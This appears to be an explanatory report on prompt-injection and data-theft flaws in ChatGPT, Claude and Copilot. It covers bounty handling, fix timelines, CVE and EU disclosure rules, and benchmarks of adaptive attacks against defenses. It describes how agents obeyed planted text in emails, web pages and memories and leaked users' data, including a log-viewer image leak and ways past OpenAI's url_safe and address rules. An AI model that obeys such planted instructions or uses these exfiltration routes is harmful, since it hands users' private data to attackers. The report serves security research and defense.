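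It took four days to confirm that the attack worked and another 77 to fix the flaw. Radware's timeline doesn't show how much of that time OpenAI spent designing a fix and how much the report spent in a queue.

Tenable had trouble getting a report accepted. In December 2024 it asked OpenAI for a security contact. An automatic reply pointed it to Bugcrowd, which Tenable said it could not use. Support staff referred it there twice more before an OpenAI employee wrote that Tenable had been using the right address. Tenable sent its report that day, describing how a web page could plant memories in ChatGPT through SearchGPT. It asked for news six times by mid-March, recorded no answer, and published the flaw while it was still unfixed.

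Tenable doesn't explain why it could not use Bugcrowd, but confidentiality may have been the reason. An earlier version of OpenAI's bounty rules required researchers to keep a flaw secret until OpenAI authorized publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days. A security company that sets its own publication dates might not want to agree to that.

Reports about chatbots are also harder to check than most, because a chatbot can invent convincing details, including patient records. Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, describes a report that ChatGPT had exposed other people's personal and health information. Whoever handles such a report has to work out whether the patient is real. Uzonyi calls this the "Hallucination–Breach Ambiguity Problem" and accuses the people who handled the report of getting it wrong. OpenAI's program later reopened the report, accepted it and paid $2,000.

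### Ratings and rewards

Bugcrowd's scale runs from P1, the most serious, to P5, for informational findings. OpenAI can change a rating if it judges the likelihood or impact differently. It first rated Parameter's account takeover P2, then raised the rating to P1 after reproducing both the running of the attacker's code and the theft of a private chat.

Parameter received $5,000, which Willison thought "a bit cheap" for such a serious flaw. It does look low next to the $100,000 maximum that DIGIT reported for the program. Uzonyi's report was also a P1 but earned less than half as much, so the top rating evidently doesn't guarantee a large payment.

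### Safety issue or security flaw

Vendors often have one team handle reports about a model's behavior and another handle reports about software, and the two teams can reach different decisions about the same weakness. Rehberger sent OpenAI two reports on ChatGPT's memory in 2024. OpenAI closed the first as a model safety issue and acted only on the second, SpAIware.

Both reports described the same weakness, which let a stranger's text write to memory. Only the second demonstrated data theft, and OpenAI fixed only the part that let the data out.

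OpenAI explained its general reasoning in its earlier bounty rules, which said that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed." Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* draw a similar line between a security loophole, which requires a fix, and an abuse risk, which is often inherent in a useful feature. This reasoning fits a model's tendency to follow any instructions it reads. It fits the memory report less well, because OpenAI could have made ChatGPT ask the user before saving anything while it was reading a web page, which would have been an ordinary product change even if it annoyed some people.

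OpenAI's rules made an exception for model behavior with a "directly verifiable security impact". A researcher who wanted OpenAI to treat a prompt injection as a security flaw therefore had to build the rest of the attack. This requirement gives the vendor better evidence and filters out many reports of a chatbot merely saying something odd, but it also lets a vendor leave a prompt injection flaw unfixed until somebody finds a complete attack that uses it.

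Anthropic has had the same argument with Rehberger. It closed his report about Claude's upload service as a safety issue, then reversed that decision. In March 2026 he reported an attack on Claude's memory. According to Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, Anthropic closed that report as a safety issue too and suggested a separate email address for model problems. He wrote to that address but got no reply.

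In his Embrace The Red blog post about the upload service, Rehberger distinguishes the two this way: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." By this test, a planted memory is clearly a security matter, since an adversary wrote it. But the test should also require a victim, or it would count every jailbreak, where the only adversary is the person typing.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, fills part of the gap. OpenAI's safety and security teams can now pass reports to each other, so a report sent to the wrong team should be less likely to get lost. The program also requires that an injection work at least half the time, which is harder to defend. This saves staff from investigating flukes, but an email that works 30% of the time would still hijack about 300 of every 1,000 chatbots that read it.

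### What the reward programs cover

The four large vendors now roughly agree that a prompt injection counts as a security flaw if it harms someone other than the person who typed it, though some say so more clearly than others.

| Vendor | Prompt injections that qualify | Exclusions | Published amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outsider's text that leaks data or triggers a harmful action in at least half of attempts | Jailbreaks, most other ways around content rules | Up to $100,000 in the security program |
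| Google | Injections that steal data or cause harmful actions | Injections and jailbreaks that affect only content | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Microsoft (consumer Copilot) | Injections with a security impact on another user | Injections that affect only the attacker, leaked system prompts | $250 to $30,000 |
| Anthropic | Data theft, as Anthropic confirmed in October 2025 | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | $100 for reports that lead only to a documentation change |

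Google's AI bounty program excludes prompt injections that only change what Gemini writes. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists injections that do qualify, including one that summarizes someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker, and one that makes Google Home unlock a door. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, Google staff admitted that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear" before the program began in October 2025.

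Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* has the most detailed price list. It files prompt injection under "inference manipulation", for which the highest listed award is $8,000. Code injection, where an attacker gets a program to run commands, can earn $30,000. An email that silently steals a Copilot user's data is thus "critical" on Microsoft's severity scale but may be worth about a quarter as much as another critical flaw. (A report that fits several categories gets the highest award, so the finder might receive $12,000 for information disclosure instead.)

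Microsoft can also decline to pay for patterns against which it is already "actively investigating broad mitigations". Every large vendor is looking for a broad mitigation of prompt injection, so the clause, if read strictly, could exclude almost any prompt injection report. Microsoft lists awards for prompt injection, which suggests that it doesn't read the clause that way.

Anthropic's public policy, as of May 2026, doesn't mention prompt injection by name. It excludes "issues related to model content and responses", and a hurried reviewer could easily classify a data theft report under that exclusion. Anthropic's separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires participants to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which makes it a poor fit for researchers who want to warn users.

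Vendors generally pay only the first person to report a flaw, and often pay nobody if their own staff found it first. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic paid no bounty for Ayush Paul's letter-by-letter attack on Claude because it had already found the problem. OpenAI likewise told Check Point that it had found the domain-name flaw in ChatGPT's sandbox itself. Both claims are plausible because the companies test their own products, but making them also saves a vendor money and some embarrassment.

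### Repairs that outsiders can't see

A claim like that is easier to check when the software runs on the customer's computer. On April 3, 2026, the researcher Aonan Guan reported a hole in the sandbox of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The news article *Even Claude agrees* quotes Anthropic as saying that it had already fixed the hole in a public code change that shipped with version 2.1.88 on March 31. Anyone can look up the change and its date.

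Version numbers also help users tell whether they have a fix. Researchers at Cisco found that an attacker could use Claude Code's memory files to make it recommend insecure programming practices, and Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. A user with version 2.1.49 can therefore see that they still have the old behavior.

When OpenAI changes ChatGPT's website or servers, everyone gets the new behavior at once, including people who never install updates, which is a great advantage. But users see no version number, and an outsider who finds that an old attack has stopped working can't tell whether OpenAI repaired the flaw, adjusted a filter or released a new model that happens to refuse it.

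Most software flaws that matter also get a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalog that companies use to track flaws and check whether they are affected. OpenAI is authorized to assign these numbers for its own products. Under a policy published in November 2025, it will generally assign them to flaws in software it distributes, and generally not to "server-side issues" (OpenAI, 2025). The policy also excludes flaws found through OpenAI's standard internal security processes. The domain-name flaw was on OpenAI's servers and OpenAI had found it internally, so it falls outside the policy on both counts.

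Not assigning a CVE number can be defended, because the number mostly serves to tell people to update, and ChatGPT's users have nothing to update. But a company might want to know that, until some date in February, text its staff pasted into ChatGPT could have leaked. It could then ask who had used prompts from strangers and change any passwords in those chats.

Other vendors have decided differently, which shows that flaws in a hosted service can have a public record. Microsoft gave CVE numbers to EchoLeak and CoSnitch, even though it fixed EchoLeak entirely on its own servers. In 2025, before OpenAI's policy existed, a ChatGPT flaw that let attackers hide harmful code in images within shared chats also received a CVE number. BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability in ChatGPT allowed for malicious SVG* gives it as CVE-2025-43714.

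The lack of a notice does more damage when customers control which version they run. Guan had earlier hijacked three programming agents, made by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, and used them to steal login keys. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that Anthropic paid him $100, GitHub $500 and Google an undisclosed amount. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 and added a passage to its documentation. None of the companies assigned a CVE number or published an advisory. A team still on an old version had no obvious way to learn that it was exposed, because scanners for outdated software rely on CVE numbers.

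### Publication and the finders' interests

People who find a flaw can put pressure on the vendor by setting a date for publication. In spring 2025 Tenable reported to OpenAI that certain links made ChatGPT submit an attacker's prompt. Tenable asked for updates in May and June but did not learn of a working fix. At the end of June it told OpenAI that it would publish its advisory in two weeks, and on July 10 it gave the date as July 14. Tenable received OpenAI's description of the new protections on July 11. The timing suggests that the deadline helped, though the protections may have been ready anyway.

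In 2023, OpenAI likewise introduced its first check on image addresses shortly after Rehberger published his attack. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has fixed a potentially serious ChatGPT flaw*, he went public because OpenAI had not responded to him.

Security companies have other reasons to publish. Radware's post on ZombieAgent advertises a webinar and invites readers to try a test version of its product for protecting AI agents. A memorable, named attack is probably worth more to such a company than a $5,000 reward. The company therefore has an incentive to pick the most alarming demonstration, leave out how often the attack failed and present the danger as one that customers need to buy protection from.

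That should lower confidence in claims about how large the threat is. It casts less doubt on whether an attack worked, at least where the vendor reproduced it and changed the product. The published timelines also call for some caution, because most come from the people who found the flaws, and they have little reason to record what the vendor was doing between emails. Vendors, in turn, have an incentive to understate flaws, since they avoid paying a reward and publishing a security notice if they classify a report as a safety issue rather than a security flaw.

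### How long repairs take

Among the main ChatGPT cases, the takeover flaw that Parameter reported has the quickest documented fix. Goyal dates the fix to October 26, 2026. According to Parameter's timeline, as relayed by 송 (2026) in *챗GPT 공유 링크 열고 버튼 한 번 누르면 공격자 코드 실행*, the company confirmed the problem on October 13, reported it on October 18 and published its findings on October 28.

ShadowLeak took longer. Radware reported it on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI said by early August that it had fixed the flaw but did not mark the report resolved until September 3, according to The Record.

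| Flaw in ChatGPT | Reported | Fixed | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter's account takeover | October 18, 2026 | October 26, 2026 | 8 days | Software |
| ShadowLeak | June 18, 2025 | Early August 2025 | About 7 weeks | Prompt injection |
| ZombieAgent | September 26, 2025 | December 16, 2025 | 81 days | Prompt injection |
| Links that submit a prompt | April 15, 2025 | July 11, 2025 | 87 days | Software |
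| Domain-name channel | Unknown (OpenAI found it first) | February 20, 2026 | Unknown | Software |

The links that submitted a prompt took longer to fix than either injection attack, even though the fault was in how the website handled an address, which is ordinary web programming. One would expect software flaws to be quicker to fix, since programmers can usually find the broken rule and test the repair, and Parameter's case fits that expectation.

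The answer also depends on what counts as a fix. OpenAI's first repair for the links reached all users after 15 days but didn't work. If that repair counts, the two software flaws with known repair times were both fixed faster than the two injection attacks. If one uses the 87 days instead, the link flaw was the slowest of the four to be fixed, and the other software flaw was still the fastest.

Even the version that favors software is weak evidence. If the type of flaw made no difference, any two of the four flaws would still have a one in six chance of being the two fixed fastest. With three flaws of each type, a perfect split in software's favor would still happen by chance one time in 20. The takeover was also rated P1 and came more than a year after ShadowLeak, so OpenAI may have fixed it faster because it was severe, or because the company had become faster at fixing flaws.

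Microsoft's record doesn't settle the question either. CoSnitch depended partly on a setting that Microsoft believed it had disabled. That sounds simple to repair, but the fixes came about eight months after the report. OpenAI could answer the question for its own products by publishing the report and fix dates for each of the 409 flaws it had rewarded by March 2026, without describing the flaws themselves.

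### Legal duties to report

No law seems to have required the vendors to disclose most of these flaws publicly. The closest is the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products. Since September 11, 2026, it has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability that someone is actively exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, fuller details within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. They must also inform affected users.

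The duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw, and the Act does not treat good-faith research as exploitation. Parameter reported its takeover five weeks after the duty began, but it had tested the attack on its own accounts and reported no malicious use. OpenAI therefore probably had nothing to report under the Act, however serious the flaw was. A vendor that never searches its logs for past attacks is less likely to find the evidence that would trigger the duty.

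The Act's coverage of chatbots is less clear. It applies to installed software, such as ChatGPT's phone app, and to the manufacturer's servers if the app needs them to work. It generally doesn't cover services that people use only through a website. ChatGPT is available both as an app and through a website, so a flaw that exists only in the web version might not be covered, even if criminals were using it.

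The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also covers websites. A company responsible for personal data must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A flaw that could have leaked data counts as a breach only if someone's data was actually lost, altered or exposed.

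The Cyber Resilience Act's remaining rules take effect on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will then have to publish information about the vulnerabilities they have fixed, once a security update is available. That wording suits software that users update themselves, but it is uncertain how it will apply to a fix that OpenAI makes on its own servers.

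## What it means for a flaw to survive a patch

When Tenable published *HackedGPT* in November 2025, OpenAI had already fixed some of the flaws, but several of the attacks worked on GPT-5, its newest model. People use "survived" to make at least six different claims about a flaw, so whether these flaws survived depends on which claim is meant, and each claim needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Test that would confirm it | Case |
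|---|---|---|
| The identical attack still works | Repeat it unchanged once every user has the fix | Links that made ChatGPT submit a prompt, May 2025 |
| A variant works | Show that the original fails and a changed version gets the same result | ZombieAgent, after the ShadowLeak fix |
| The fix is missing from another app or feature | Try the original attack in the vendor's other products | ChatGPT's Mac app, which launched without url_safe |
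| Planted instructions remain in users' accounts | Plant a memory in a test account before the fix and look for it afterward | Memories planted by SpAIware |
| A new feature reopens the route | Switch the feature off and see whether the attack stops | Popups from ChatGPT's web page preview |
| The underlying weakness is untouched | Have the model read planted text with a harmless aim and see whether it obeys | Fake notices in ChatGPT's page summaries, May 2026 |

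The remedies differ too. Someone whose app lacks a protection needs an update, and someone with a planted memory has to delete it. If OpenAI hasn't yet blocked a variant, users can only disconnect their accounts or wait.

Permiso in effect ran the last test in the table when it used a web page to make ChatGPT add a fake security notice to a summary. OpenAI had described its strict rule on web addresses four months earlier, but that rule limits where data can go and, as Embrace The Red notes, is not presented as a defense against prompt injection itself.

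### Repeating an attack unchanged

The links that submitted an attacker's prompt are the clearest case of an attack that still worked after it was fixed. Tenable's timeline also shows why the date of a retest matters. On April 22, 2025, only 1% of users had the fix, so anyone who tried a link that day would almost certainly have found that it worked, even if the fix was effective. By May 6 everyone had the fix, so when Tenable found the problem still there, it could fairly conclude that the fix had failed. Two days later OpenAI asked Tenable for ideas on repairing it.

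A website either submits the prompt in a link or doesn't, so a few attempts are enough to retest it. Attacks that depend on persuading a model are harder to retest because they fail some of the time even without a patch. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an attack that works half the time, five straight failures would happen only about 3% of the time if nothing had changed, so they are decent evidence that something has. For an attack that works a tenth of the time, it takes 29 straight failures to bring that chance below 5%.

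Even when an attack fails many times in a row, OpenAI may have blocked only one wording of it. The instructions on Rehberger's SpAIware test page stopped working in July 2024, but a changed version worked until OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September. Anyone who retested only the original in August would have wrongly concluded that the flaw was gone.

### Tenable's retest on GPT-5

Tenable combined its seven findings into four demonstrations, three of which it showed on GPT-5.

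| Demonstration | Shown on GPT-4o | Shown on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| A blog comment adds a phishing link to ChatGPT's summary | Yes | Yes |
| A blog comment makes ChatGPT leak private data through images | No | Yes |
| A prepared website takes over the answer to an ordinary question | Yes | Yes |
| A planted memory leaks data in every conversation | Yes | No |

TechRadar's *Researchers claim ChatGPT has a whole host of worrying security flaws* notes that Tenable did not specify which flaws remained on GPT-5, but Tenable's demonstrations largely show which ones did. The three on GPT-5 used five of the seven findings: the blog comments, the search results, the Bing links, the conversation injection and the display bug that hid instructions from the user. The other two were the planted memory and the links that submit a prompt, which OpenAI had added protections against in July. Tenable doesn't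 report whether it tried the memory attack on GPT-5, so its absence from the demonstrations isn't evidence that GPT-5 resisted it.

The retest is limited evidence about GPT-5 itself, because only the data theft required the main model to follow an attacker's instructions. The Bing links and the display bug exploited the software around the model, so even a much more resistant model would not have fixed them. In the phishing and search demonstrations, the attacker's text took over SearchGPT, the separate model that reads web pages, and Tenable doesn't say whether OpenAI had changed that model too.

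OpenAI told Tenable on July 11 that it had improved url_safe, but the Bing links still worked in the GPT-5 demonstrations. OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August, so the links must have kept working for at least three weeks after that message.

OpenAI had planned to shut down GPT-4o when GPT-5 arrived, but users protested, and within days chief executive Sam Altman said that paying users could keep it (Fortune, 2026). Anyone who kept using GPT-4o missed whatever resistance to attacks OpenAI had trained into GPT-5.

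Tenable had found that a link to ChatGPT could specify which model would answer. An attacker could in principle have used such a link to send a paying user's question to the older model, which security engineers would call a downgrade attack. Tenable doesn't report trying this, and by the time GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's July protections should have stopped such links from submitting their prompts automatically.

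OpenAI has since removed both models from ChatGPT, retiring GPT-4o and the Instant and Thinking versions of GPT-5 on February 13, 2026, about three months after Tenable's report, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists March 11 as the retirement date for the GPT-5.1 models. Nobody can now repeat Tenable's demonstrations in ChatGPT exactly as published, although developers could still use the retired models in their own products through OpenAI's API. Retiring a model doesn't repair the software around it, so a fix for the Bing links and the display bug depends on whether OpenAI also changed the website and its address checks.

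### Apps without url_safe

When OpenAI introduced url_safe in December 2023, its server checked whether an address was safe, but the ChatGPT website had to request this check and act on the result. Every other ChatGPT app needed its own code to do the same, as Embrace The Red pointed out at the time, and the iPhone app had none.

Rehberger guessed that OpenAI had chosen this design for speed, because ChatGPT displays an answer while the model is still writing it. He suggested moving the check to the server, where one change would protect every app. Instead, OpenAI launched its Mac app in 2024 with the gap he had warned about, which the Android app also had. A user who was protected from the image leak in a browser could still have been exposed to it in the Mac app, using the same account on the same computer.

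OpenAI closed the gap in its Mac app with version 1.2024.247 in September 2024, nine months after the warning and 17 months after Rehberger first reported the image leak.

In August 2025 Rehberger noticed that the check no longer appeared in the traffic between the browser and OpenAI (Embrace The Red). This would be expected if OpenAI had moved the check to its servers, but the company had not answered his questions about the fix.

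Anthropic had a similar gap. Willison (2024) quotes a researcher's announcement that Anthropic had fixed an image leak in Claude's iPhone app, along with a warning that mobile apps often have such leaks too.

### An image that loaded in the developer's logs

In November 2025, almost two years after OpenAI began protecting the ChatGPT website, PromptArmor reported the same kind of image leak in a product that most ChatGPT users never see. Companies build assistants on OpenAI's models through its API, and OpenAI gives their developers a log viewer, a web page where they can read past conversations. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* demonstrates the attack on a mock tool that helps a bank check its customers' identities:

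1. The tool gathered information about a customer from six sources. One of them contained text from the internet in which an attacker had planted instructions.
2. A user asked the assistant about the customer. The model followed the planted instructions and wrote an image address containing the customer's private data.
3. The tool's own defense worked. A second model judged the answer malicious and blocked it, so the image did not load.
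4. A developer opened the flagged conversation in OpenAI's log viewer to find out what had gone wrong. The viewer displayed the blocked answer with its formatting and loaded the image, which sent the customer's passport details and finances to the attacker.

Because the defense worked, the developer had a reason to open the dangerous conversation. The bank could not have prevented the leak by improving its filter, because the image loaded on OpenAI's page rather than in the bank's app.

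Apps that remove images from answers could have the same problem. The user may see a strange, empty reply and click the thumbs-down button, which can prompt a developer to look at the log. PromptArmor shows a reply of this kind from Perplexity but doesn't claim to have taken data from Perplexity's logs. It also found that several of OpenAI's tools for building and testing assistants loaded images without protection.

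PromptArmor sent its report through Bugcrowd on November 17 and answered several rounds of questions. On December 4 Bugcrowd closed the report as "Not applicable", and PromptArmor published its findings. OpenAI then said it had not seen the report, because Bugcrowd had handled it. It confirmed the flaw, reopened the report on January 22, 2026, and indicated that a fix was underway.

As of July 2026, PromptArmor's timeline still ended there, with seemingly no later announcement. OpenAI may well have finished the fix, since it had accepted the report and knew how to block images. A developer could check safely by putting a harmless image from their own server into a test conversation and opening that conversation in the log viewer. If the server receives a request, the viewer still loads outside images.

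### Old memories and new features

A fix that stops new attacks can leave the results of old ones in place. OpenAI could clean these up more easily than most software makers, because it stores ChatGPT's memories on its own servers. It could search them for entries that match a known attack, then delete those entries or warn the user. But OpenAI would have to scan very private information, and if the search were careless, it might delete genuine preferences. The published timelines for SpAIware, Tenable's memory attack and ZombieAgent don't mention such a cleanup.

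A new feature can undo a fix without changing it. OpenAI described its strict rule on web addresses in January 2026 and introduced the preview for web pages the next month. Check Point then found that popups from the preview could send a chat history to an outside site, which the rule was meant to prevent.

PromptArmor found another leak in Codex for Everything, an expanded version of OpenAI's programming agent Codex that can do everyday tasks and use connected apps. According to PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data*, a malicious email could make the agent send out the complete contents of other emails without anyone having to approve it. The result resembles ShadowLeak, but it would show that an old flaw had returned only if the data left by a route that OpenAI had already closed in ChatGPT.

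A new feature can also make an unrepaired flaw more serious. The image leak Rehberger reported in 2023 exposed the current conversation. Memory let an attacker collect future conversations as well, and after ChatGPT began keeping a history of recent chats, an attacker could also take some past ones. Rehberger wrote in 2025 that the root cause "keeps coming back to bite ChatGPT".

### Why fixes are often incomplete

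A researcher's report usually contains one working attack, and the quickest repair is to block that attack. Engineers can test such a repair in minutes, and a narrow change is less likely to break something else. Finding the whole class of attacks takes longer, and the vendor may have to redesign a popular feature to stop them.

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from adding text to web addresses. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* attributes ZombieAgent's success to a failure to restrict the addition of a single letter. Radware explains it slightly differently, saying that ChatGPT added nothing because the attacker had written out every address in advance. Either way, OpenAI had blocked only one way of putting private data into a request. Any request that depends on private data can leak it, even if the data only determines which page ChatGPT opens. OpenAI's second fix came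 closer to blocking all such requests by limiting which links from emails ChatGPT would open.

An earlier rule had a similar weakness. Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot* reports that ChatGPT would open a page or display an image only if its address had already appeared in the conversation. The rule was meant to stop attackers from getting private data added to an address, but Imperva found a bypass. Even without a bypass, such a rule offers limited protection when an attacker can put text into the conversation, because that text can include addresses.

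Trusting a whole domain causes a different problem when that domain forwards visitors elsewhere, as Bing's search links do. Tenable called this "essentially an open redirect as a service". Permiso's link shortener also forwarded visitors in May 2026, four months after OpenAI had warned about forwarding. Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* describes how each display of the answer sent a request to the attacker's server. A check can follow an address to its final destination before approving it, but this takes time, and the site may forward visitors somewhere else the next day.

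The apps and the log viewer lacked the protection for an organizational reason. OpenAI had a working check, but someone had to add it to each product. Rehberger considers this the final real-world risk of the January 2026 rule, and writes that he has often run into the same problem in his own work. A company can reduce the risk by giving all its teams one shared component for displaying a model's answers, with the check built in. It can also test every new product against a standard set of old attacks before launch. Either measure might have stopped the flaw in the log viewer, where the attack was a plain image request of the kind OpenAI had known about since 2023.

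OpenAI could block far more than it does, as its Lockdown Mode shows, but users would lose features. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* lists live browsing, agent mode, Deep Research and file downloads among the features lost. Turning off Deep Research would have stopped ShadowLeak, but the people exposed to it were using ChatGPT because they wanted Deep Research to read their email.

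OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, has said that Lockdown Mode is "not meant for everyone" and that the loss of functionality is worthwhile for people at elevated risk. Willison (2026), who quotes Stuckey, concludes that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined data thief, and this seems right. OpenAI has chosen to accept some risk for most users in return for a more useful product. It warns that constant false alarms teach people to ignore them, which is a reasonable argument for that choice.

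### Was the flaw "never fixed"?

OpenAI appears to have fixed ShadowLeak, even though Radware was stealing email from ChatGPT again within weeks. Radware reports that OpenAI confirmed and fixed the flaw, and its press release, republished by CIO Influence (2025), commends OpenAI's collaboration. Radware sells protection against such attacks, so it had little reason to exaggerate OpenAI's success. Its later tests also found that ChatGPT refused to add data to an address even when explicitly told to, the step ShadowLeak depended on.

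OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak stopped the original attack, but a variant still worked. OpenAI notified Radware of the fix on September 3, 2025, and Radware reported the variant, ZombieAgent, 23 days later. ZombieAgent started from the same kind of email and defeated the protection that OpenAI had added after ShadowLeak, so it is fair to call the first fix incomplete, but not to say that the flaw was never fixed.

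According to Radware's timeline, OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on December 16. The timeline doesn't mention a retest, so the evidence for this fix is somewhat weaker than the evidence for the ShadowLeak fix. Rehberger thinks an attacker could still spell out small amounts of data using pages that OpenAI's crawler has already recorded, but he hadn't recently tested the feature when he wrote that, so a further variant is plausible but unproven. If OpenAI didn't clean up old memories, a rule planted by ZombieAgent could still be in someone's account, although the addresses in the attacker's email should no longer work.

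The claim fits the domain-name channel least well. OpenAI had found the problem itself, and it finished deploying the fix 38 days before Check Point Research published the attack. Check Point relays OpenAI's confirmation of the fix and doesn't describe its own retest, but there seems to be no report of anyone using domain names to get data out of ChatGPT's sandbox since then.

In September 2026, Check Point again got data out of the same kind of sandbox, this time through the package store that all accounts shared, but this was a new flaw rather than the survival of the old one. The attack did not get past OpenAI's fix for the domain-name channel. It used an error in a separate service, which OpenAI had to repair separately. If every later leak from the sandbox counted as the survival of the first flaw, no repair to the sandbox could ever count as successful.

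These three attacks do share a weakness, in that the model followed an attacker's instructions. Someone who says "the flaw was never fixed" about this weakness is probably right, but should specify which flaw they mean. Otherwise, a listener will reasonably think that the published attack still works.

### What the fixes achieved

OpenAI calls the prevention of such leaks "an ongoing security engineering problem, not a one-time fix" (OpenAI). The record gives this some support, though it could also be an excuse for incomplete repairs. In early 2023 an attacker could send a long piece of stolen text to any server in one image request. After OpenAI added url_safe, an attacker needed either a trusted site with logs the attacker could read or a set of addresses that passed the check. ZombieAgent needed a long list of prepared addresses, and the January 2026 rule also requires a crawler to have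 recorded each of them. Rehberger, who has criticized OpenAI's repairs more than most, agrees that attacks have become more complex.

The fixes can also make attacks easier to detect. In 2023 Rehberger pointed out that url_safe gave OpenAI a central record of the addresses ChatGPT was about to display. An attacker who spells out a name letter by letter leaves a conspicuous pattern in that record, which OpenAI could spot by checking it.

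These gains are largest against ordinary criminals, who would have to find a new bypass each time OpenAI closed the last one. They are smaller against a skilled team with a valuable target. Radware got around the ShadowLeak fix within 23 days of learning about it, and a spy agency could presumably do so as quickly.

Old reports also become unreliable in ways outsiders can't easily see. Tenable's early 2025 advisories on the Bing links, planted memories and manipulated search results all state that OpenAI has yet to deploy a solution. That was accurate at the time, but OpenAI has since changed its address check at least twice and retired the models involved. It can also change its servers or filters without telling anyone. An attack published in 2025 may have stopped working a week later, so claiming that it still works requires a new test.

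Even a report from 2026 may not show whether a flaw still works. eWeek found no sign of a fix in Permiso's timeline for ChatGPhish. That is good evidence that Permiso had not heard of a fix by May, but it doesn't establish whether ChatGPT would still load the same images in December.

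## Can the underlying weakness be removed or contained?

OpenAI's fixes to ChatGPT mostly blocked a way to send data out or a way to write to its memory. The model can still mistake a stranger's text for an instruction. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) compares this problem to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

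The argument behind this prediction has four steps:

1. A language model reads its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text.
2. It tells the two apart by a judgment it learned in training, because nothing in the software enforces the difference.
3. Learned judgments are sometimes wrong.
4. An attacker can search for text that the model misjudges, and then use it.

If all four steps hold, a patient attacker will eventually find an attack that works. Most of the practical disagreement is about how long the search takes and how often the attack succeeds, which the four steps don't determine.

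### The comparison with SQL injection

The fullest official case for the first two steps is David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. SQL injection, the attack on databases that gave prompt injection its name, can be properly fixed with "parameterized queries". The program sends the database a command with blanks in it and supplies the values separately. The database never runs anything that arrives in a blank, so if a visitor types a command into the name field of a form, the database just stores it as a name.

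A language model has no such blanks. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a similar fix, and warns that security staff who think of it as another SQL injection will expect one. The post instead compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its special powers by someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so its owner has to limit the damage that confusion can do.

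The first step of the argument may not always be true. ChatGPT's software already labels text by its source, though Ye and colleagues' experiments showed that models use such labels loosely. The argument doesn't rule out a future model that handles the two kinds of text through separate channels.

The second step looks more durable. A database never needs to run a customer's name as a command, but people often ask a chatbot to act on instructions in text the chatbot reads, such as following the setup steps on a page or answering the questions in a landlord's email. Whether a sentence in that email is a legitimate request depends on what the user meant, so putting emails in a separate channel wouldn't settle it. Some judgment by the chatbot seems unavoidable as long as people want this kind of help.

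### Defenses against an attacker who adapts

Developers have tried to improve that judgment through training. In 2024, OpenAI researchers described one method, the "instruction hierarchy", which ranks the sources of text. The developer's system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks web pages and other tool results. Training includes many conflicts between these sources and rewards the model for obeying the higher-ranked one. The result is a learned tendency, which is weaker than the database's rule because the model can still misidentify the source of a text.

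*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of such methods. It covers 12 published defenses against prompt injections and jailbreaks, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Those evaluations usually used a fixed list of old attacks, or automated attacks not adapted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense, with a program that proposed an attack, tested it on the defended system, and used the response to write a better one. Some versions trained the attacking model on its own successes, and others kept the most promising texts and altered them over many rounds. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defenses in an online competition.

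Most of the 12 fell to more than 90% of attacks. The table gives the automated results for the defenses against prompt injection.

| Defense | How it is meant to work | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from outside text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
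| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate filter screens the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate filter screens the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the job again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

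Meta SecAlign had let through 2% of a standard set of old attacks, and the first two defenses had let through as few as 1%. Someone choosing a product by those figures would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

The attacks that beat Prompt Sandwiching help explain why. The defense reminds the model of the user's task, so attackers presented the harmful step as something the task required. The reminder then had no effect, because the model treated the step as part of the user's request. Many of the texts that got past the filters also looked like ordinary office policy, and a filter strict enough to catch them would have blocked a lot of genuine mail.

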